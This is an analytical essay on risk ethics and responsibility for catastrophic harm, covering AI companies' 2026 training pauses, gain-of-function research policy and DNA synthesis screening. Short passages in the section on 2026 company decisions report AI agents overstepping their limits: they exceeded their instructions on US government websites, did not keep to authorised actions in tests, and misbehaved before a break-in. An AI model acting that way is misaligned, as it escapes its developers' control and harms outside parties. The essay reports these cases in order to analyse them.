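"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes several groups, any of which could do something that affects everyone. Each group estimates the project's total value, with some random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. A harmful project therefore goes ahead if just one group is too optimistic. In the middle of the nineteenth century many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". The mousepox researchers were still trying to control the resulting plagues some 140 years later.

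If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups that each make the right decision 95% of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Errors are rarely independent. Groups that read the same papers, run the same tests and hire each other's staff tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one went ahead would be just 5%. If the correlation between their errors were one half, the chance would be about 25% under a standard statistical model.

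Correlation between groups' errors also makes second opinions less useful, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. If ten groups each had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project and their errors were independent, a majority vote would approve it about three times in a million. If they all made the same mistake, the vote would approve it 5% of the time, the same as a single group.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss voting as one of several remedies. Groups could also pool their evidence, follow existing laws and institutions, or act only when they expect a project to have a large benefit, and require a larger one when more groups are able to act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain genetic experiments until they had discussed the dangers together. It is less clear who should get a vote, since two of the three groups able to carry out a project might favour it even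 if nearly all of the millions of people affected would reject it.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't arise if only one group can act, or if somebody else can block the project. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one pessimist can stop something good. Some people also doubt that acting alone has done much harm overall, as the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past scholars may have been too obedient for other reasons. History is also a weak guide to engineered pandemics, because one failure could outweigh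 many successes.

### What developers know and outsiders don't

Weeks before Hugging Face discovered the break-in, OpenAI had signs that its agents were misbehaving. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about their systems' risks and have only weak obligations to share it with governments.

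People can't reward careful developers if they can't tell which ones are careful. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Likewise, an investor has little reason to pay for precautions that nobody can check, and a laboratory's neighbours can't object to an experiment they don't know about.

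Private information can lead a developer to take too much risk when it can keep the gains, leave others with the harm and conceal how likely the harm is. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would use what it knew to decide well, perhaps better than the public could. Knowing more can also make a company more cautious, because its own engineers see its failures first. The public sees less, so it may overestimate the danger or underestimate it.

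Sometimes developers have no private information about a risk to reveal. When scientists disagreed about the flu experiments, nobody knew the true risk. A developer that does have such information can make its claims more believable, for example by giving outside evaluators access or by putting the claims in a document that it could face legal consequences for falsifying.

### What AI companies did in 2026

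In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict for a race in which competitors know each other's capabilities, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The change is defensible, since a pause that hands the lead to a more careless company may make nobody safer, but every company in the race can make the same argument.

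Other decisions that year were more cautious. In August OpenAI announced that, for models it meant to release, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run at the end of the month. In late September, it paused training of its latest models after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again.

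OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Cancelling a nearly finished product is expensive, though OpenAI later published a safety document for its next version, GPT-6.2.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from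 work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also quotes him as saying that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could erase about half of it.

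Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The blogger still believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

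OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than Anthropic's delay because they followed embarrassing incidents, after which continuing unchanged could have led to lawsuits and new laws. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop for a while and stay in business, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible. But the pauses with known lengths lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to continue.

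The leaders' public statements fit the race model better than they fit indifference to outsiders. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, with support from Altman, of OpenAI, and Musk. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted the government to be able to halt work on a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. For now, Anthropic will wait only 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on more capable ones, except for safety research. A company in a race might well accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

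In an essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each advance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A company that ignored harm to strangers would have little reason to ask for a limit on its own speed. It might still ask if it expected the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, or if it thought they would never pass. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up. A few companies that refuse to slow down can keep the others racing.

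### Do developers already bear some of the risk?

A disaster would hurt a developer even without a court order. Altman accepted in September that focusing more on safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out what it did, and the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

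Employees can push for caution too, because good AI researchers are hard to replace. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Such a warning is easier to believe when the speaker gives up money by leaving. But if the most worried people leave, those who remain may object less, and many of them own shares that gain value if the next model succeeds.

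Fear of death discourages executives from pursuing projects that look suicidal, but it may do little to stop them from imposing a small risk on billions of people. Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Its chief executive runs the same risk of death as a stranger on another continent, but stands to gain a fortune and a place in history. He could sensibly accept a risk for himself that the stranger would refuse. If he believes a rival would be more careless, he may even think that hurrying makes his own family safer.

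Fear of regulation has probably grown since October. The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made AI safety laws more likely. A company that expects strict rules after a disaster has a reason to prevent one. But the rules would also bind its competitors, so the company whose mistake led to them would pay only part of the cost of complying, and careful companies could have to pay too.

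## Who should set the limit of risk, and who should answer for harm?

A developer can estimate the risk of a disaster correctly and still have no right to impose it on other people. Philosophers disagree about what would justify imposing such a risk. British safety regulators have nonetheless set numerical limits on risk, while AI companies mostly define the limits they set for themselves by what a model can do. Many people usually contribute to a harm, and the one most to blame may not be the one who could have prevented it most cheaply.

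### Justifying the flu experiments

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people have a right not to have others endanger their health or property, but that good enough reasons can override it. If nothing could override this right, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town where other people live. The difficulty is deciding which reasons are good enough.

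The simplest rule would be to require consent from everyone put at risk. The staff of the flu laboratories had at least chosen to work there, but the other seven billion people had not agreed to the risk, and under this rule any one person could have stopped the work by refusing. Hansson points out that such a rule would also let you stop your neighbour from heating his house with coal and let him stop you from driving. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. But a cautious person might refuse any experiment that could start a pandemic, while a bolder one might accept it for the sake of a vaccine, and Hansson objects that nobody has shown how the two would reach agreement.

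Professional risk analysts usually accept an activity if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. For the flu experiments, this means comparing the lives that better vaccines and warning systems might save with Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, or with the 0.04 that follows from Fouchier's estimate.

Hansson has two objections to this method. The first is that averages are a good guide when a decision covers many similar events, but a single pandemic doesn't average out. If a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. The second is that the method ignores who gets hurt. Hansson imagines a gas leak that one repairman can fix, with a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would then have a 0.1% chance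 of dying. Sending him means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him. This example is less relevant to the flu experiments, because they spread the risk over many people instead of concentrating it on one, though the people harmed could still be different from those who benefit.

Compensation might make up for that. Paying afterwards wouldn't work in the worst case, because the dead can't be compensated and no laboratory could pay for a pandemic, so the money would have to come in advance. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn. At that rate, a laboratory with Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of expected deaths would owe the world between £3.3 billion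 and £2.3 trillion a year, or between 47 pence and £330 a person. On Fouchier's estimate, it would owe about £70,000 altogether. Nobody could set the price without first settling the scientific dispute. Some people would also rather refuse both the money and the risk, and compensation gives them no way to do so.

Hansson first considers a rule that nobody should bear a risk unless its benefits to her outweigh it. This would ban nearly all driving, since a stranger's car trip doesn't benefit you. But people can trade risks, as drivers do when they accept the danger from each other's driving. The trades don't have to match. Someone who lives beside a factory and never buys its products may use things from another factory, whose neighbours breathe its fumes. Even a trade that benefits everyone can be unfair, as when one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it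 would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a person should bear a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that leaves her better off.

The flu experiments benefit people unevenly, although a supporter could say that they meet this test because everyone is vulnerable to pandemics and everyone gains when scientists study viruses. The bioethicist Alta Charo, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, expects the benefits to go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries. A farmer far from any hospital shares the danger of a virus escaping but may get the vaccine last.

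Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it is vague about what counts as the system. If the system is all medical research, the rule could justify almost any single experiment, because medical research as a whole benefits nearly everyone. The benefit is much more doubtful if the system includes only experiments that make flu more transmissible. The narrower reading seems fairer, because people could still benefit from the rest of medical research without these experiments.

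### Selgelid's eight principles

Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University, wrote *Gain-of-Function Research* for the US National Institutes of Health while the government was pausing its funding for some of these experiments. He doubted that an assessment of risks and benefits could settle the matter alone, partly because people disagree about values, such as whether scientific knowledge is worth having for its own sake. He proposed eight principles, each of which moves a project towards the acceptable or unacceptable end of a scale rather than passing or failing it. The table applies them to the ferret experiments.

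| Principle | What counts in a project's favour | The ferret experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Research imperative | The question is important | Whether H5N1 could naturally become a pandemic virus is important |
| Proportionality | The work will probably answer the question, with benefits that outweigh the risks | Scientists disagreed about both |
| Minimisation of risks | Precautions are reasonable, and no safer research would do as well | Staff took many precautions, but critics proposed safer research |
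| Manageability of risks | People could control the consequences | Pandemic flu is very hard to contain |
| Justice | Those who bear the risk also benefit, and victims get compensation | The risk was worldwide, but richer countries stood to gain more |
| Democracy | Decisions reflect citizens' values | Scientists and officials decided |
| Evidence | Good evidence exists about risks, benefits and public values | Risk estimates differed by a factor of millions |
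| International outlook | Other countries accept the work | American and Dutch institutions decided, though a pandemic would spread everywhere |

The experiments do best on the importance of their question and worst on democracy. The principles have no fixed weights, so a funder who cared most about the question's importance could still approve the experiments. This flexibility helps when comparing unusual projects, but it gives little protection to someone who wants to know how much danger other people may put her in.

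### Limits in numbers

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits, for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds.

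HSE proposed a separate limit for disasters, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after some improvements. The limits for individuals also have a political origin. HSE first set out its approach in 1988 in response to Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station and held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. All these limits reflect what British politicians and regulators were willing to tolerate, and another country could reasonably choose different ones.

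The flu estimates show why disasters need their own limit. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest inputs give a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 2 million people. Each person's chance of dying is then about 1 in 35 million a year, far below HSE's limit of 1 in a million for a broadly acceptable risk. The withdrawn guidance extended the disaster limit to other death tolls by assuming that the tolerable frequency halves when the number of deaths doubles. By that rule, a pandemic that kills 2 million should happen less than once in 200 million years, and the laboratory's risk would be 20,000 times the limit. Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years would easily meet that limit, but it would fail if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion, because the limit would then be once in 140 billion years.

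HSE didn't intend its limit to apply this broadly. It called its figures guidelines and said that the disaster limit applied directly only to major industrial installations. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE also did not force operators to reduce a risk solely because of the number of people who could die at once.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each require stronger security and tighter controls once a model reaches a certain capability threshold. One of these thresholds, OpenAI's High rating for biology, describes what a model could help somebody do. Unlike HSE's limits, it does not set a maximum yearly chance of death.

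*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers' practice with established risk management, which usually relies on explicit methods for deciding what level of risk is tolerable. AI developers often consider "marginal risk" instead, meaning the danger that a model adds to some baseline. Developers may choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. A company that compares each model with its previous one can release ten models, each 10% more dangerous than the last, and call every increase small, even though the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model it started from. If companies compare their models with their rivals' models, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

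Developers have a good claim to a large part in setting thresholds, because they know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks when a model does something unexpected. A regulator who demanded an estimate of the yearly chance of death would probably get a number no more reliable than the flu estimates. But developers' knowledge is a much better reason to let them measure the risk than to let them decide how much risk strangers should bear, since engineers have no special authority on that. At the most hazardous British chemical sites, the operator writes a safety report, and HSE's inspectors judge it by criteria the operator didn't choose.

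Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. An AI company that sets its own threshold both benefits and decides, while most people who bear the risk have no part in the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one company had asked the public how much risk it would accept, or had sought regulators' views. A company that sets its own limit can also change it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

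### Many hands and the cheapest precaution

Even a well-chosen limit leaves some chance of harm, and if harm occurs, somebody has to answer for it. Responsibility can be *forward-looking*, a duty to prevent harm, or *backward-looking*, being answerable for past harm through blame, punishment or payment. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer even if someone else pushed him into the water. If she does her best and fails, only the person who pushed him is to blame, but if she was asleep, she is to blame as well.

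In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result, because each did a small part and may not have known about the rest. OpenAI had this problem before the Hugging Face break-in, because the warning signs reached different staff at different times.

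Blaming the person in charge is simple, but she may have known nothing about what caused the harm. Blaming the whole company gives no particular employee a reason to act differently next time. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what she contributed and what she knew or should have known. This requires records of who saw what, which outsiders seldom have.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi focused more on reducing costs than on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, within the bounds of justice. One way to do this is to make the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm at the least expense, bear the cost of the accident. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent and to skip those that cost more.

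### One attack and five parties

Imagine a software company that sells an assistant for biologists, built on another firm's AI model. A man who claims to be a researcher subscribes, gets help with a dangerous virus, orders DNA and starts an outbreak. The software company never checked who he was. The DNA supplier never checked his order, and the state didn't require it to.

Suppose that attacks like this cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and that each of the three companies could take one precaution. All the figures are invented.

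| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Make the model refuse more biology questions | $60 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| Deployer | Check who its customers are | $5 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| DNA supplier | Screen orders and customers | $10 million | $80 million | $70 million |

On Calabresi's principle, the DNA supplier should bear the cost. Once it screens its orders, $20 million of expected harm remains. If the deployer's checks would still stop a fifth of that, they would cost $5 million to prevent $4 million of harm and would no longer be worth doing. Telling everyone to take every precaution could therefore waste money. The answer would change if the attacker could order from another supplier that doesn't screen, because the first supplier's screening would then prevent much less harm.

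The attacker could have avoided the harm at no cost by leaving the virus alone. He deserves the most blame, and the state should punish him. But having to pay damages is unlikely to deter someone who wants to cause mass deaths, and he could never pay them anyway.

Fairness can be a reason to hold the developer responsible, even though its precaution isn't worth the cost in the table. The developer built the capability, could foresee misuse because it had tested for it, and earned money from every sale. Someone who thinks that those who profit from a risk should bear its losses would make the developer pay, even if it wasn't careless. Someone who judges people by their conduct, as Thompson did, would blame the deployer more, because it skipped a cheap and obvious check.

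The state had the power to make every supplier within its borders screen orders, so it had a strong duty to prevent such attacks, even though it sold nothing and intended no harm. Legislators who knew about the gap and left it open share some of the blame.

These principles can coexist if different parties can carry different kinds of responsibility. The attacker can go to prison while the supplier starts screening and the state requires the supplier's competitors to screen too. The principles conflict over who should pay the victims. Courts also have their own rules about when a later crime relieves an earlier party of liability. Calabresi's principle has the advantage of encouraging whoever can best prevent the next attack to do so, but it depends on figures like those in the table, and nobody knows the true ones.

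### When anyone can download the model

The problem is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run. There may be no deployer. An attacker can use the model on his own computer, where nobody can vet him, see what he asks or cut him off, and he can retrain it to remove its refusals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may not know how their models affect the world, especially if the models are open.

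Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do very little to prevent harm, and the cheapest cost avoider is more likely to be the DNA supplier or the state. But the developer could have kept the weights private, and it can't take them back once they are published. There is therefore a good argument for holding it to a higher standard of care, when it decides whether to publish, than a company that can still change its safeguards or withdraw access.

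But open models also let independent scientists study AI and build on it without asking permission. The developer earns little or nothing from most downloads, so if it had to pay for all later misuse, it might stop publishing even models that do far more good than harm.

A developer may also argue that withholding its model would have prevented nothing because a similar one was already available. This can be a fair defence, but if ten developers publish similar models, each can use it by pointing to the other nine, and then nobody is responsible for the public having such a model. The defence is weakest for whoever published first, and for anyone who published knowing that the others were about to.

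### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who is responsible for dealing with AI's risks and who is most exposed to them. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks and seven kinds of actor, and experts rated only the risks they knew about.

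Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Governments, regulators and standards bodies also had a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI had a median of 2 or 3 for most risks. On a similar scale for vulnerability, their median was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while the median for developers was typically 3 or 4.

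Saeri and colleagues point out that this mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility is normal. Passengers are the most vulnerable to plane crashes, but engineers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing them. However, aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to hold them to it, while comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. The team also warns that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which no one is held accountable because responsibility is spread across everyone. Developers and governments, the two groups with the highest ratings, could fail together if developers under competitive pressure persuade governments to weaken the rules.

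The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. For weapons and cyberattacks, their average estimate was 21% if organisations and governments added no new precautions, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. Even 12% over five years is about 1 in 40 a year, which is more than 100 times the frequency that HSE would call intolerable for an industrial accident that kills 50 people.

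These probabilities may be unreliable. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. About 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies.

The responsibility ratings have different limitations. Each rating combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so two experts could both give developers a 5 for different reasons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that much of the disagreement about responsibility was moral. More data wouldn't resolve it, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone an authority on it. The ratings also don't show how to divide compensation, since developers and governments could both get a 5. Experts were asked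 who should address the risks, so one who gave developers the top rating might still want somebody else to compensate the victims.

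## How does biotechnology divide responsibility?

The US government assigns responsibility for dangerous biology mainly through conditions on its research grants. Scientists who take federal money must judge the danger of their own experiments, their institutions must check that judgement, and a government panel reviews doubtful cases. From October 2027, these scientists must also buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Most of these rules don't apply to companies that take no federal money. Bills in Congress would require every supplier to screen orders, and heads of leading AI companies support the idea, although DNA suppliers would do most of the work.

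### From Asilomar to the funding pause

The scientists who stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974 met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and almost everyone involved in the decisions was a scientist.

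In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Any institution that took NIH money for such work had to set up a biosafety committee. Today such a committee must have at least five members, including two who have no other connection with the institution and represent the people living nearby.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Its city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under stricter conditions. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that, unlike federal policy even now, bound every laboratory within its limits regardless of who paid for the research.

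The feared outbreaks never happened, and NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Perhaps the precautions worked, but gene splicing also turned out to be less dangerous than the scientists at Asilomar had thought.

The ferret experiments of 2011 exposed a different weakness, because the government's advisers considered the danger only when the papers were ready to print. Flu researchers voluntarily paused similar work for about a year. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required agencies to regularly review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave universities duties too. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous.

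That pause ended in 2017, when the health department began to review such projects one at a time. By early 2022 it had reviewed only three, partly because the agency that wanted to fund an experiment decided whether to send it for review. A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it.

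### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening people's immunity to it, or the vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
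- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

(Creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, comes under the first.)

To fall under the ban, an experiment must be intended to produce one of these outcomes, actually produce one or have a "substantial risk" of producing one. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or the loss of a major farm export. Harm from dangerous information counts too.

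Research that could "potentially" produce one of the outcomes may still get funding after review. Research falls into this category if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". If they think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely, the project needs no special review. The policy puts no numbers on any of these terms, so a scientist who sees a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible has to guess whether 5% is substantial or merely non-trivial.

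The review panel must make sure that a project stays out of the prohibited category. It can't approve a prohibited experiment even if the laboratory is unusually safe, so the investigator's plan for reducing risk has to change the experiment itself. Under the 2017 rules, reviewers could recommend funding for a dangerous experiment if they thought its benefits justified the risk.

The ferret experiments would now almost certainly be ineligible, since the researchers set out to make a bird virus spread between mammals. Fouchier's precautions wouldn't change that. His very low estimate of the risk might not help him either, because the policy's test is whether serious harm "could" result, with no minimum probability. In effect the government has put the burden of proof on the people who propose the experiment, as Lipsitch wanted.

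### Who has to do what

| Party | Before the money arrives | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Judges whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attests to the answer in writing | Keeps checking, stops if the work may have become prohibited, and reports it within 24 hours |
| Institution | Certifies the application and helps to assess risks and benefits | Rechecks reviewed projects at least once a year |
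| Funding agency | Checks the investigator's answer and sends potentially dangerous projects to the panel | Enforces the terms of the grant |
| Review panel | Makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days | May audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous |

The policy calls the panel an "independent third-party review body". Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It is therefore independent of the laboratory but not of the government. It can finish a review within 30 days in a public-health emergency or for national security.

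An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A single researcher's violation may count against her employer. Grant agreements will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance could owe the government several times what it received. These penalties give universities a strong reason to supervise their scientists, but they don't compensate people infected by an escaped virus.

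The investigator, who wants the grant, is the first to judge whether her project is potentially dangerous. If she says it is, she faces months of review and perhaps a refusal; otherwise, she may face no further scrutiny. The audits are meant to correct for this incentive, but the policy caps them at 25% and sets no minimum.

People who live near the laboratory have a smaller role than they had under the 1976 system. The policy requires each institution to have a new committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, but only encourages it to include somebody from the local community.

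The policy treats purely computational research much more lightly. A scientist may use software to design a new virus, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. This threshold makes sense for laboratory accidents, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone, but it works less well for misuse, because someone else could make the virus from a published design.

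AI is making that gap more important. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an August 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers hoped they would lead to new treatments. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI's use in biology, but the policy creates no duties specifically for developers of AI models that produce such designs.

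### Is the wording too broad?

The seven outcomes come from Trump's 2025 order, which virologists objected at the time covered too much ordinary science. For example, researchers change a virus's host range when they adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, and they breed drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises. In the summer of 2025, NIH had scientists suspend dozens of projects under the order, including work on tuberculosis.

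The requirement of serious harm to society is supposed to exclude harmless experiments, but applying it requires guessing what could happen. In a guide to the policy, a law firm calls the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research critical and advises institutions to have procedures they can defend (Mondaq, 2026). A university that could lose five years of funding over one wrong answer has good reason to treat every doubtful project as prohibited. Scientists might then abandon useful work that the government would have allowed.

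The text is also inconsistent about benefits. It opens by saying some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition of such research tells readers to weigh the research's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm.

Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a supporter of the policy, NIH's director Jay Bhattacharya, who named three principles behind it: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, all biomedical research must be monitored for risk, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting that risk. The policy also states that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products.

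A better argument for broad wording is that lists of pathogens can leave out agents that unexpectedly turn out to be dangerous. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of scientific societies, that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy centres on consequences. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents on the 2012 list. A federally funded team that accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, as the Australians did, would now have to consider whether it had done prohibited research. If so, it would have to stop and report the work within a day.

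That argument supports a broad duty to stop and ask, which delays a harmless project by a few months. It gives much less support to a broad ban. The agencies' guidance will determine how many projects are wrongly classified. One part of the policy gives the agencies 180 days to issue it, and another gives them 120. Until the guidance and the panel are in place, the 2025 suspension continues to cover potentially dangerous research as well.

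### How a supplier screens an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it online. The customer enters a DNA sequence, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment.

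Synthesis screening means checking both the order and the customer. It usually goes as follows:

1. Software compares short stretches of the ordered sequence with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist works out whether it matters. Harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives, so false alarms are common.
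4. If the concern is real, the supplier asks what the customer wants the DNA for and whether the customer is allowed to have it.
5. The supplier ships the order, or refuses it and reports it to the authorities.
6. The supplier keeps a record, so that investigators can later trace the DNA.

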